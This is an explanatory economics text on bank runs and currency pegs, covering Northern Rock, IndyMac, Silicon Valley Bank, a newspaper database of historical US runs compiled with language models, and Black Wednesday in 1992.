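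Shin also argues that most of these lenders did not withdraw for fear that others would, as people do in a Diamond–Dybvig run. Many had borrowed to invest and had to keep enough capital to cover their possible losses. A lender with capital E that must hold V of capital for each pound of assets can hold at most E/V in assets. With £2 million of capital and V at 2%, it can hold £100 million. If market turmoil raises its measure of risk, and so V, to 4%, it can hold only £50 million and has to cut its lending, whatever it thinks of Northern Rock or the other lenders. The lender is being prudent, but its withdrawal looks like a run to the bank that loses the money.

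Northern Rock was badly placed to absorb such cuts because its common equity, the money put in by its ordinary shareholders, was only about £1.95 billion, or 1.7% of its assets. If lenders as a group had come to require equity of 3% of assets, the same £1.95 billion would have supported only £65 billion of assets. The bank would have had to sell about £48.5 billion of mortgages or raise new capital in the middle of a crisis.

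If this explanation is right, a self-fulfilling forecast about Northern Rock had little effect in August, because lenders withdrew from the whole market at once. Shin accepts that coordination among lenders played some part. But if so, the run was on every institution that relied on this kind of funding, not on Northern Rock in particular.

### The report and the guarantee

On the evening of Thursday, September 13, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had sought the Bank of England's support. The Bank officially announced the support on Friday morning, and savers began to line up outside Northern Rock's branches. The Bank's decision to lend should in principle have reassured them, since it made Northern Rock less likely to run out of cash, but it also showed them that Northern Rock could not raise enough money anywhere else.

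British deposit insurance gave many savers a reason to act on the news. It covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so it paid at most £31,700. If the bank failed, a saver with £20,000 could lose up to £1,800, and a saver with £50,000 could lose up to £18,300. Either might also have to wait for the insured part. It was reasonable to spend an afternoon in line to avoid that, even for someone who thought the bank would probably survive.

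Press reports at the time estimated that savers had withdrawn about £1 billion on Friday and about £2 billion by Monday, September 17, or roughly 4% and 8% of retail deposits. That Monday the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, announced that the government would guarantee deposits at Northern Rock, and the lines soon disappeared. But some savers still withdrew their money, and retail deposits fell by £13.9 billion between June and December, far more than the press estimates for those first days.

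The people on television were also not typical of the savers who left. Shin points out that most of Northern Rock's retail deposits came by mail, by telephone, over the internet or from offshore accounts, rather than from branch customers. Shin calls the branch deposits the most stable, but even they fell by 46% between the end of 2006 and the end of 2007. The other retail deposits fell by 56% taken together.

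### What the BBC's report changed

Northern Rock had already been short of cash for a month when an accurate BBC report helped start the retail run. Savers who had not known about the bank's private search for a buyer learned on Thursday night that the search had failed and the bank needed public money.

The broadcast itself brought this discovery forward by only one night, because the Bank of England made its announcement the next morning. Without the BBC, savers would have heard the same news from the Bank, perhaps with a fuller explanation. The effect of the broadcast is therefore smaller than the effect of the news. If the support had stayed secret, the savers might not have run, but Northern Rock would still have had to replace the wholesale funding that it had lost. (Whether central banks should give such support in secret is a question for a later section.)

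Once the lines had formed, some people probably joined because of the lines rather than the news, though nobody recorded how many savers came for each reason. In the Diamond–Dybvig model, a public event like the television pictures of the crowds can sustain a run. The savers' withdrawals greatly increased the cost of the rescue. By December, wholesale lenders had withdrawn about £15 billion and savers about £14 billion, and the Bank of England had lent Northern Rock nearly all of the combined amount.

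## A senator's letter about IndyMac and the messages about Silicon Valley Bank

In June 2008 a US senator publicly questioned whether IndyMac, a California mortgage bank, could survive. Depositors responded by withdrawing more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in about a day, while Twitter users posted thousands of messages about a run. Many of SVB's depositors were technology start-ups that shared the same investors and followed one another online.

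### Senator Schumer's letter

IndyMac made or bought mortgages and sold them to investors, often without checking the borrowers' incomes. Investors stopped buying such loans in late 2007, which left the bank holding $10.7 billion of them, according to the *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) by the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General. By May 2008 the bank held $11.2 billion, and borrowers were at least 90 days behind on 12.2% of these loans.

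On June 26, Senator Charles Schumer of New York sent IndyMac's regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and the FDIC, a letter suggesting that the bank was close to failing, and he released it to the public. Depositors then withdrew about 7% of the $19.06 billion the bank had held in deposits in March. (The Inspector General later put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion, or 8%.) The OTS closed the bank on July 11.

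The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) blamed Schumer the day it closed IndyMac. *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008) called the run after his letter "the immediate cause of the closing" and argued that the letter had taken away the time IndyMac needed to find a buyer or new capital. Schumer replied that weekend that "everything that was talked about in our letter was already public", according to The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac's Failure*.

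Both could be right. A warning, like Diamond's false newspaper story, can start a run without telling depositors anything new about the bank, because they expect one another to react. The letter was a public signal, which is information that everyone receives and knows that everyone else has received. Schumer's reply is a good answer to the charge that he revealed secrets, but it doesn't settle whether he started the run.

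Neither side was neutral. The OTS had a reason to blame someone else, because it had given IndyMac its second-best rating in every annual examination from 2002 to 2007. It took no enforcement action until June 2008, and that month it still left the bank off its list of problem institutions.

### Whether IndyMac could have recovered

The OTS's case depended on IndyMac having had a real chance of rescue. An OTS regional director told the Inspector General that an investment firm had discussed putting about $1 billion into the bank, and that investors' interest had waned after the letter. The head of that firm then told the Inspector General's staff that the firm had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision.

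Even $1 billion would probably have been too little. In March 2008, three months before the letter, FDIC analysts estimated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to avoid failing. In April they noted that $12 billion of its certificates of deposit would mature within six months, while its unused credit lines came to about $3.5 billion. If holders had not renewed just 30% of those certificates, they would have withdrawn $3.6 billion, more than the credit lines could supply.

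The size of the eventual loss also suggests that IndyMac was already insolvent. The FDIC at first expected the failure to cost its insurance fund $4 billion to $8 billion, then raised its estimate to $10.7 billion by December. The run can explain only a small part of that loss. If IndyMac had met all $1.55 billion of withdrawals by selling loans at 60 cents on the dollar, it would have had to sell about $2.6 billion of loans, at a loss of roughly $1 billion. House prices kept falling after July, so the December figure probably overstates how bad the loans looked in June, but even the lowest estimate is about four times the loss from such a sale.

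Treasury OIG concluded that the run contributed to the timing of the failure, and that IndyMac was "already on a course for probable failure" when the letter came out. The evidence supports this. The OTS admitted that the bank was in distress, so the two agencies disagreed mainly about how much a few more months would have helped. If the bank was still losing money, closing it earlier may have reduced the insurance fund's losses.

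### Silicon Valley Bank's bonds and depositors

SVB had invested heavily in long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Its annual accounts showed a further $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity of about $16 billion.

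A bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years and then returns $100 is worth only about $80 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that can wait still gets its $100. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende explain that such losses need not make a bank insolvent if it holds the bonds to maturity, but that withdrawals can force it to sell. Waiting avoids the loss if depositors stay and accept almost no interest. If they demand 4%, the bank loses $2.50 a year on every $100, and ten years of those losses are worth the same $20 today. If they leave, the bank may lose the $20 immediately. SVB is hard to place in the three-zone model, which takes the return on a bank's assets as given, because what SVB's bonds were worth to it depended partly on whether its depositors stayed.

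SVB's depositors had good reason to watch one another. Federal insurance covered up to $250,000 per depositor, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026) reports that the uninsured share for all American commercial banks peaked at 47.4% in late 2021. A small group of top depositors held 39% of SVB's deposits.

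On Thursday, March 9, depositors withdrew $42 billion. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later told the Senate that they had asked for another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators closed the bank that day.

### What Twitter data show about the run

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023), since revised several times, is the main study of Twitter's part in the run. It uses about 5.4 million tweets, posted since January 2020, that mentioned the stock ticker of a publicly traded American bank. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*, report that the number of tweets using SVB's ticker, mostly from investors, began to rise at about 9 a.m. on the morning of the run. Tweets that used the bank's ordinary name, as a customer would, rose about two and a half hours later.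 This order fits the idea that investors alerted depositors, although both groups could have been reacting to Wednesday's announcement at different speeds.

Some people had warned about SVB on Twitter well before March. Cookson and colleagues found that users rarely retweeted even the most prescient warnings until the run had begun. The warnings were public, but a depositor who saw one had no reason to think that other depositors had seen it too.

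To estimate Twitter's effect on other banks, Cookson and colleagues ranked banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run, then compared the banks' stock-market losses between March 1 and March 14. Using earlier tweets matters because a falling share price attracts comment, so tweets from the run itself could be an effect of the losses. In the first draft, from April 2023, the most-discussed third of banks lost about 6 percentage points more of their market value. The difference was 6.6 points in the June 2023 draft and 4.3 in the latest revision, from August 2025.

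Twitter exposure mattered most for banks that were already weak. In the June 2023 draft, banks with both large bond losses and many uninsured deposits lost about 30% of their value if they had a lot of Twitter activity, and about 15% if they had little.

Cookson and colleagues have also changed their view of how the tweets mattered. In 2023 they reported that negative tweets led to immediate falls in share prices. In the 2025 revision, they find that negative sentiment does not amplify the risk of a run, but attention does, especially when users retweet messages widely. One would expect this if depositors cared less about any one user's opinion of a bank than about how many others were reading the tweets.

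The study cannot show that anyone read a tweet and then withdrew money. It had no hourly deposit data, so it used share prices as a stand-in for the severity of a run. It did find larger outflows of uninsured deposits at banks with high Twitter exposure, but those figures cover a whole quarter. If a depositor moved $5 million at 11 a.m. on March 9, quarterly data cannot show whether the tweets came before or after. The Twitter data also excludes phone calls, emails and private group chats, which may have carried the same warnings among SVB's customers.

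### What the payment records add

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (2024), Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, used confidential records of large transfers between banks to identify runs. They counted a bank as having suffered a run if its net outflow on any day from March 9 to March 14 exceeded five standard deviations of its usual net outflows. Of 663 banks, 22 met this test. Some lost as much as 10% of their assets in a day.

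Their results weaken the case for using share prices to identify runs. Thirty banks lost more than 20% of their market value, but only nine of them suffered a run. Of the other 13 banks with runs, four had no publicly traded stock, so the remaining nine must have had smaller falls in price or none. A study that used the 20% threshold to identify runs would have wrongly included 21 banks and missed 13 of the 22 that had runs.

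Small savers hardly took part in the runs of March 2023. At the banks with runs, the value of outgoing payments rose much more than their number, which suggests that a few very large depositors were moving their money. The system that carries most household payments showed nothing unusual. Tweets are therefore unlikely to have caused a panic among the general public, but they could still have influenced a few hundred finance directors.

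Public information seems to have helped coordinate those large depositors. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer runs, yet many banks with worse finances than those that suffered runs had none. Having publicly traded stock was a strong predictor of a run, perhaps because everyone can see a falling share price. On Friday, most of the money left the affected banks after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed, so a true official announcement seems to have set off withdrawals elsewhere. On Sunday the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature, a New York bank that had also failed. The guarantee did not cover depositors at other banks, 19 of which suffered runs on Monday. The unusual outflows then stopped as abruptly as they had begun, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog.

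### Why the money moved so fast

*Dissecting Depositor Flight*, published in the FDIC's *Staff Studies* in May 2026, analyzes the failures of SVB, Signature and First Republic using the banks' own deposit and wire records. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* quotes its finding that SVB and Signature each lost half their deposits in three business days. IndyMac had lost about 7% of its deposits over eleven business days. Fully insured retail customers generally stayed until the banks failed, while the largest uninsured depositors were the most likely to leave. Withdrawals continued even after the government guaranteed every deposit at two of the banks, as they had at Continental Illinois in 1984.

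Faster technology is only part of the explanation. Cipriani and colleagues cite research that found banks with fewer branches and higher spending on information technology lost more deposits. But they also cite the economist Jonathan Rose's point that large depositors could already wire money electronically when they ran on Continental. SVB's depositors had unusually large sums at stake, and unusually few of them could empty the bank.

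Social media may also affect deposits when there is no crisis. Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, studied non-core deposits at American banks from 2009 to 2022. These are mainly large uninsured time deposits and money placed through brokers, and they tend to leave when a bank's profits fall. They were 74% more sensitive to profits at the third of banks with the most tweets than at the third with the fewest. The difference appeared only when profits were worse than usual, and it was larger where tweets drew more likes and retweets.

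Popular banks may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so the study also used a change outside the banks' control: in November 2017, Twitter doubled its limit on message length. After the change, banks that had previously received little attention got about 38% more tweets, and their non-core deposits became more than twice as sensitive to profits. Tweets did not predict a bank's later profits, which counts against the idea that Twitter users just had better information.

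These percentages describe a slow outflow. On average, a bank whose return on equity was 10 percentage points lower lost non-core deposits worth about 0.8% of its assets over two quarters. The 74% figure is imprecise, because the standard error of the baseline sensitivity is larger than the estimate itself.

### SVB without Twitter

SVB's depositors would probably have run without Twitter. On March 8 the bank told them that it had lost money and needed more. Nearly all their deposits were above the insurance limit, and their investors could have reached them by phone. Twitter may have shortened the run from several days to one, and it let customers who might otherwise have waited see that others were withdrawing.

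A few extra days could have mattered, because the banks that survived runs that month did so by borrowing, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks (lenders that their member banks own) and in some cases from the Federal Reserve. Cipriani and colleagues found that by the end of June the average survivor had recovered the deposits it had lost relative to other banks, though it was paying much higher interest. SVB would have found this harder, because its bonds yielded too little to cover a higher interest bill for long. Twitter therefore probably affected when SVB failed more than whether it did. This is less certain than for IndyMac, whose borrowers had already stopped paying. SVB's losses came from interest rates and would have shrunk if rates had fallen or its depositors had stayed.

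## Whether historical bank runs came from weak banks or from fear alone

Continental Illinois, Northern Rock, IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank all had serious problems before their creditors ran. But runs mostly become famous when the bank fails, so these four cases cannot show how often fear alone closes a sound bank. Economists have argued about this since the 1960s. Most of their evidence comes from the United States before 1934, when runs were common and there was no federal deposit insurance.

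### The dispute over the Depression

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that many of the roughly 9,000 bank failures of the Great Depression resulted from "self-justifying" runs on banks that were illiquid but solvent. They relied on national statistics and historical accounts rather than individual banks' balance sheets. Their best-known example was the Bank of United States, a New York bank whose failure in December 1930 was the largest in American history up to that time. Friedman later called it a "perfectly good bank". He and Schwartz thought its collapse destroyed confidence in other banks and made the Depression much worse.

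Correia and colleagues summarize later historians' objections to this example in the review that set out the three-zone model. The Bank of United States grew very fast in the 1920s and lent unusually heavily on real estate, which was losing value. It also lent to insiders and used fraud to hide its problems. Examiners knew about these problems well before December 1930. The bank was therefore probably insolvent or close to it when depositors ran.

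Gary Gorton studied the timing of panics in *Banking Panics and Business Cycles* (1988) and found that they were largely predictable responses to bad economic news. Depositors who learn that a recession is coming know that some banks will lose money, but they can't tell which ones, so they may withdraw from sound banks as well as unsound ones. But the timing of panics cannot show whether the sound banks survived.

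Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason compared individual banks to test whether weakness or fear alone caused bank failures. Their 1997 study covered the Chicago panic of June 1932, in which depositors ran on both solvent and insolvent banks. The banks that failed had lower market values and weaker balance sheets than the survivors, and had relied more on expensive borrowing even before the panic. Calomiris and Mason concluded that the panic had not caused any solvent bank in Chicago to fail. In 2003 they extended the comparison to the whole Depression and found that most failed banks had visible weaknesses beforehand, and that panics mainly brought their failures forward.

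Matthew Baron, Emil Verner and Wei Xiong argued in *Banking Crises Without Panics* (2021) that a country can have a banking crisis without widespread runs. Where panics did occur, bank share prices had usually fallen first, which they took as a sign that investors had already recognized the banks' losses. This is good evidence that panics seldom start without cause. But shareholders can also sell because they expect a run, so part of the earlier fall in prices may have reflected a forecast of the panic.

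### Four thousand runs in old newspapers

Studies of failed banks leave out the runs that banks survived. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, searched American newspapers from 1863 to 1934 for runs on both failed and surviving banks. They started with 372 million articles and used keywords and a cheap language model to discard all but about 800,000. A more capable model extracted the banks, dates and events from the rest. The researchers then grouped the articles by bank, had three language models classify each group, and generally used the majority classification. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks.

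| What happened to the bank | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed open | 1,435 | 36% |
| It closed temporarily and reopened | 639 | 16% |
| It failed | 1,910 | 48% |

Most runs did not end in the bank's failure. Of the 10,341 bank failures found in the newspapers, 8,431 happened without a reported run.

Correia and colleagues compared strong and weak national banks, which had federal charters and whose accounts the government published. These banks suffered 1,280 of the runs. The researchers scored each bank's fundamentals by estimating its chance of failure from its accounts, including its retained profits, liquid assets and reliance on expensive borrowing. They weighted each item using only data from earlier years, so the scores did not benefit from hindsight.

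A run raised a national bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, from an average of less than 1%. The increase was 59 points in the weakest tenth of banks and about 10 in the strongest tenth. Weak banks also had more runs. In a typical year, about 110 of every 10,000 banks in the weakest tenth would suffer a run, and roughly 65 of those would fail. In the strongest tenth, fewer than 25 of every 10,000 would suffer a run, and only two or three would fail.

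Some banks survived runs, which is hard to reconcile with the Diamond–Dybvig model, where every run destroys the bank. Gorton's explanation allows for such runs because it assumes depositors can mistake a strong bank for a weak one.

The database also supports Gorton on what starts runs. Given one bank that later suffered a run and one that did not, a score based only on the banks' accounts would rank the first as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For runs that banks survived, the figure is only 62%, but adding local and national economic news raises it to 76%. For failures, it is 87% using the accounts alone. A bank's accounts therefore predict failure well, but they are a poor guide to runs that the bank survives.

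About 30% of runs ended in bank failure when another bank in the same city had also suffered a run, compared with about 44% otherwise. A run was about 7 percentage points more likely to close the bank when the share of businesses failing in the state was one percentage point higher. These patterns make sense if a run elsewhere mainly spreads fear, whereas failing businesses also leave the bank with unpaid loans.

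### Runs caused by false information

If fear alone can close a bank, some banks should fail after runs that start from a mistake. Correia and colleagues found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to specific misinformation or confusion. In one case, newspapers reported that the First National Bank of Minneapolis had closed, after confusing it with the First National Bank of Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered at the Merchants National Bank to watch a famous boxer deposit his money. Other people mistook the crowd for a run and started a real one.

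Of the cases in the historical record, these come closest to testing whether sunspots can cause runs. The boxer's visit is almost a pure example, since it had nothing to do with the bank's condition. The Minneapolis report differs slightly because it made a false claim about the bank itself, as Merton's rumor did. A newspaper can correct a false claim, which may end the run before the bank runs out of cash.

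About 11% of the 53 misinformation runs, or about six, ended in bank failure. With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain. Treating the runs as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23%, and Correia and colleagues' standard error gives a slightly narrower range of about 4 to 18 percentage points. Even 23% is well below the 40-point increase in the failure rate after other runs, so we can be fairly confident that misinformation runs were less likely to end in failure.

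The result for strong banks is much less certain. None of the misinformation runs on banks in the strongest third ended in failure, but the published estimates imply only about 11 such runs. Even if the true failure rate were 20%, 11 runs would produce no failures about one time in twelve.

The way the researchers identified these runs may also make them look less dangerous than they were. They instructed the language models to count a run as misinformation only if an article indicated that the report was false, and to exclude runs that the articles blamed on bad loans or fraud. A journalist whose local bank had just failed had less reason to call the rumor about it false. If the database missed just five such failures, the rate would be 11 out of 58, or 19%. (The run on Continental Illinois would probably not have qualified either, because the press also reported its bad loans.)

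At least one bank in the group failed after newspapers had called the rumor false. In January 1924 depositors ran on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. The bank closed, examiners judged all its assets doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29% of their money. The rumor may have determined when the bank closed, but the bank would probably have failed anyway. In slides for a July 2026 conference, Correia and colleagues reported that hidden losses were involved when misinformation runs led to failure. This is evidence against the idea that fear destroyed sound banks, although a closure can itself cause some of the losses discovered afterward.

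### How strong banks survived

The researchers also recorded what newspapers said each bank had done in response to a run.

| Response reported | Banks that survived | Banks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid depositors who asked for their money | 67% | 24% |
| Publicly displayed its strength | 46% | 14% |
| Had its books examined | 33% | 70% |
| Received new money from owners or investors | 26% | 29% |
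| Stopped all payments | 25% | 91% |
| Borrowed from another bank | 18% | 13% |
| Got help from a clearinghouse | 13% | 9% |
| Limited withdrawals | 11% | 7% |

Public displays included having a "truckload of cash" delivered to the bank. Like the signals that start runs, the delivery was visible to everyone, but it gave depositors a reason to expect others to stop withdrawing.

A clearinghouse was an association through which a city's banks settled payments with one another. During a run, it could lend to a member bank or inspect that bank's books. Correia and colleagues found that a run was about 14 percentage points less likely to close a national bank in a city with a clearinghouse. An inspection could reassure depositors that a bank was sound, but it could also confirm that a bank was insolvent, which helps explain why failed banks had more inspections.

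The table cannot show which measures saved banks. A bank with plenty of cash could pay everyone who came, so paying may have been a sign of strength rather than the reason the bank survived. Every failed bank had, by definition, stopped payments. Cities with clearinghouses probably differed from those without them in other ways too.

Banks often had little time to respond. In nearly 40% of runs, the bank closed its doors the same day, and almost all the failures came within about a month of the run. But closing for a few days gave a solvent bank time to find cash. A bank that loses a large share of its deposits electronically in one day, as Silicon Valley Bank did, may not have that time.

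### Missing runs and wrong labels

The database depends on what newspapers printed and how the language models classified it. To check it, Correia and colleagues compared it with four other lists of runs and failures, including one of 271 runs that eight undergraduates found by searching newspapers. The database contained about 95% of the events at national banks, but only about 86% of the students' runs at banks of all kinds. Most of the missing events were left out because the researchers had no article about them or no record of the bank.

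These comparisons are reassuring about how many recorded runs the database missed, but they leave out runs that no newspaper reported. They also don't show how many of the database's entries are false. The researchers say they found very few missed runs or false entries caused by the language models.

Newspapers were less likely to cover small banks, especially if the bank survived the run. This would make runs on small banks look more likely to end in failure than they were. Among the largest quarter of national banks, a run raised the chance of failure by 33 percentage points, close to the 38 points for all national banks, so the gap in coverage probably does not change the main result.

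The 8,431 failures without a reported run are harder to interpret, because many of those banks may have suffered a run that no reporter noticed. Just before they failed, national banks with a reported run lost only about 5 percentage points more of their deposits than national banks without one.

### Whether the failed banks were solvent

The weak banks that runs closed may have been insolvent, or solvent but in the vulnerable range. Researchers look at how much receivers recovered after a failure to tell which.

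According to Correia and colleagues' review, recoveries averaged 75% of what failed banks owed and were low even at banks that had suffered runs. Suppose a bank owed $100 million and the receiver recovered $75 million. If closing the bank destroyed no value, it had been insolvent by $25 million. But if the closure destroyed a quarter of the assets' value, for example because the receiver was worse at collecting loans than the banker, the assets had been worth $100 million and the bank had been just solvent.

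The conference slides give lower average recoveries, 52% of assets and 66% of deposits. From recoveries at individual banks, Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks account for at most 7% of failures if closure destroys no value, and at most 20% if it destroys a fifth of the bank's value. These limits are low enough to reject the idea that most failed banks were sound. But fear could still have caused many failures, since 20% of the 2,650 national bank failures in the database would be about 530 banks.

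The Depression may be an exception. Examiners who studied failed banks usually blamed bad loans, the economy or poor management, and rarely named runs as the main cause, except during the Depression. In the newspaper database, 35% of runs between 1863 and 1913 ended with the bank failing. The share was 60% between 1914 and 1928 and 63% between 1929 and March 1933.

Most of this rise came after Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 but before the Depression. Correia and colleagues suggest two explanations. The Federal Reserve may have prevented panics at healthy banks, so that the remaining runs were mostly on insolvent ones. Or it may have displaced the clearinghouses and other private arrangements that had helped banks survive, making runs more dangerous. The low recoveries after 1913 favor the first explanation but do not rule out the second.

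Comparing individual banks also cannot fully test Friedman and Schwartz's argument about the whole banking system. Suppose that runs force ten banks to sell their bonds, and the fall in bond prices wipes out the capital of an eleventh. If depositors run on the eleventh bank the next year, it will appear in the data as a weak bank, even though the earlier runs caused its weakness. The evidence on individual banks favors Calomiris and Mason's view that fear often started runs but seldom closed a clearly strong bank. It is much less certain how many banks failed in the early 1930s because runs had already damaged others.

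### Harm to banks that survived

At banks that survived a run, deposits and loans each fell by an average of about 7% of the bank's earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. The declines were larger at banks that had closed temporarily, where deposits fell by about 15% of assets. Correia and colleagues found almost no decline at banks in the strongest third.

Even a false report could do some damage. When misinformation set off a run that the bank survived, its deposits fell by about 5% of assets and recovered within two years, but its loans were still down by about 5% of assets after three years. These runs had no significant effect on total deposits or lending in the city, because depositors moved their money to other local banks. Borrowers who depended on the bank named in the report may still have had to find another lender.

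Runs on weak banks were followed by much larger losses than runs on strong ones. Deposits and lending in the affected city fell by more than 20% over the next few years. In a sample of 30 large cities between 1917 and 1935, manufacturing was about 5% lower a year after a run on a weak bank, but there was no such fall after runs on strong banks. Some of this decline probably came from the same local downturn that had weakened the bank and frightened its depositors.

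## The attack on the pound in September 1992

Selling of the pound rose sharply after newspapers published a remark by Helmut Schlesinger, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. On September 16, 1992, which became known as Black Wednesday, the Bank of England spent $22.6 billion of its reserves trying to hold the pound above an agreed floor against the German mark, but the government had given up by that evening.

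The floor was part of a currency peg, a government's promise to hold its currency at or near a stated rate against another. Like a bank's promise to pay all its depositors on demand, a peg can be easy to keep until many people test it at once.

### The pound's floor and German interest rates

Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system that kept European currencies within bands around agreed rates, in October 1990. The pound was allowed to move 6% either side of a central rate of DM2.95, so its floor was about DM2.77, according to a history of the crisis by Alexis Stenfors of the University of Portsmouth. If the pound neared the floor, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its foreign reserves or raise interest rates to make pounds more attractive. The Bundesbank had the same formal duty to support weak currencies, but in practice the countries with strong currencies did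 much less.

After reunification in 1990, the German government borrowed heavily to support the former East Germany, and the Bundesbank raised interest rates to hold down inflation. Britain was in a recession, and *Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) puts its unemployment at over 10%. It needed lower rates, but as long as it stayed in the ERM, its rates could not fall far below Germany's. If marks paid 9% and Britain cut its rate to 6%, for example, anyone who trusted the peg could earn 3 percentage points more by moving from pounds to marks, and the Bank of England would have to buy the pounds they sold.

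Economists still disagree about what else was wrong. Some think Britain had joined at too high an exchange rate. Others blame Danish voters, who rejected the Maastricht Treaty on European monetary union in June 1992 and so gave governments less reason to endure high interest rates. Eichengreen and Naef (2021), in *Imported or Home Grown?*, add the weak dollar as a cause. Investors who left the dollar mostly bought marks, which pushed the mark up against the other European currencies. Eichengreen and Naef estimate that a fall in the dollar from 1.6 to 1.4 marks added four times as much pressure on those currencies as a one-percentage-point rise in the Bundesbank's interest rate.

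### Schlesinger's remark and Black Wednesday

At a meeting of European finance ministers on September 4–5, the British Chancellor, Norman Lamont, harangued Schlesinger about cutting German rates. Schlesinger would say only that he saw no immediate need to raise them, which Lamont then described to the press as a firm promise. A week later Italy devalued the lira by about 7% against the other ERM currencies. Britain refused to devalue with it, and the Bundesbank made only a small rate cut.

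On Tuesday, September 15, Schlesinger told reporters from *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal* that a more comprehensive realignment of currencies would have been better, and that he could not rule out further pressure on exchange rates. He may not have known they would quote him. Naef (2022), in *A small remark with big consequences*, gives a stronger version of the remark, that there would have to be a wider realignment, which traders took to mean the pound would fall.

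Traders sold pounds heavily on Wednesday. At 11 a.m., more than an hour after its usual time for such announcements, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12%. In the afternoon it announced a further rise to 15%, but the selling continued. At about 7 p.m. Lamont announced that Britain was leaving the ERM, and the rise to 15% never took effect.

The rate rises failed partly because betting against the pound was cheap. Suppose a trader borrows pounds at 10%, exchanges them for marks that earn 9%, and expects the pound to fall by 10% if Britain leaves the ERM. Holding this position for a week costs about 0.02% of its value, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a fall that week is above about 1 in 520. Even if the trader pays 15% to borrow the pounds, a chance above about 1 in 87 is enough. The trader also loses a little if the pound recovers, but a currency near its floor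 is unlikely to rise much in a week.

The investor George Soros ran the best-known fund to make this bet. His position is usually reported as about $10 billion and his profit as £1 billion. The Treasury later estimated the cost to Britain at £3.3 billion, a figure Danielsson also gives. The loss was much smaller than the reserves spent because the Bank had received pounds in exchange. If it sold DM2.77 for each pound and the pound then fell to DM2.40, buying the marks back would cost about £1.15.

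### Two traders and a central bank

Maurice Obstfeld first argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1984) that a peg could collapse because people expected it to, even if it could otherwise have lasted forever. He developed the idea after the ERM crisis in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), published in a journal in 1996.

The simplest version has two traders and a central bank that defends its peg until its reserves run out. Each trader has 6 units of the local currency and can hold them or sell them to the central bank for foreign currency. Selling costs 1. If the reserves run out, the price of foreign currency rises by half, so a trader who has exchanged all 6 units gains 3, or 2 after the cost. If both traders sell and the reserves can't cover both sales, each gets half of the reserves.

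| Central bank's reserves | If one trader sells | If both sell | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Seller loses 1 | Each loses 1 | Both hold |
| 10 | Seller loses 1 | Each gains 1.5 | Both hold, or both sell |
| 6 | Seller gains 2 | Each gains 0.5 | Both sell |

A trader who doesn't sell gets 0 in every case. With reserves of 20, the traders' combined 12 units cannot break the peg, so neither sells. With 6, either trader can break it alone. With 10, one trader's 6 units are too few, but if both traders sell, they exhaust the reserves. Each then gets 5 units of foreign currency and gains 2.5 before the cost of selling, so each should sell only if the other will. This is the vulnerable range, where selling has strategic complementarity, as withdrawing does in a bank run. Chamley (2012) compares this to a stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch the stag only if they act together.

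This game does not fit Britain well, because the Bank of England could have kept buying pounds for longer than it did. Ickes (2006), in *Lecture Note on Crises*, reports that Britain's foreign reserves were worth 116% of its monetary base, the cash and central bank deposits that support the rest of the money supply. In principle, the Bank could have bought back the entire base. But that would have left the economy with no base money, and long before that point interest rates would have risen higher than the government was willing to accept.

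### How expecting a devaluation makes the peg harder to keep

Obstfeld's other mechanism depends on how much the government is willing to endure to keep its peg. Lenders who expect a currency to fall demand extra interest to hold it. If they see an even chance of a 10% devaluation within a month, they will want about 5% extra for that month, or 60% at an annual rate. A government that was willing to keep its peg at 10% interest may devalue rather than pay this.

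High rates were especially painful in Britain because most homeowners had mortgages with variable rates. On a £50,000 mortgage, the announced rise from 10% to 15% would have added up to £2,500 a year. Many of these homeowners were core Conservative voters, and the Conservative government still set interest rates itself. Currency traders could see this, so they had reason to doubt that the government would keep rates high for long.

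Expectations can also affect the decision through wages. *Crises and Multiple Equilibria* (Angeletos, 2013) presents a version in which the public forms its expectations first and the government then chooses its policy. If workers expect a devaluation to raise prices, they ask for higher wages, which raises employers' costs. If the government keeps the peg, employers' goods become too expensive abroad and unemployment rises. The government can avoid this unemployment by devaluing, as the workers expected.

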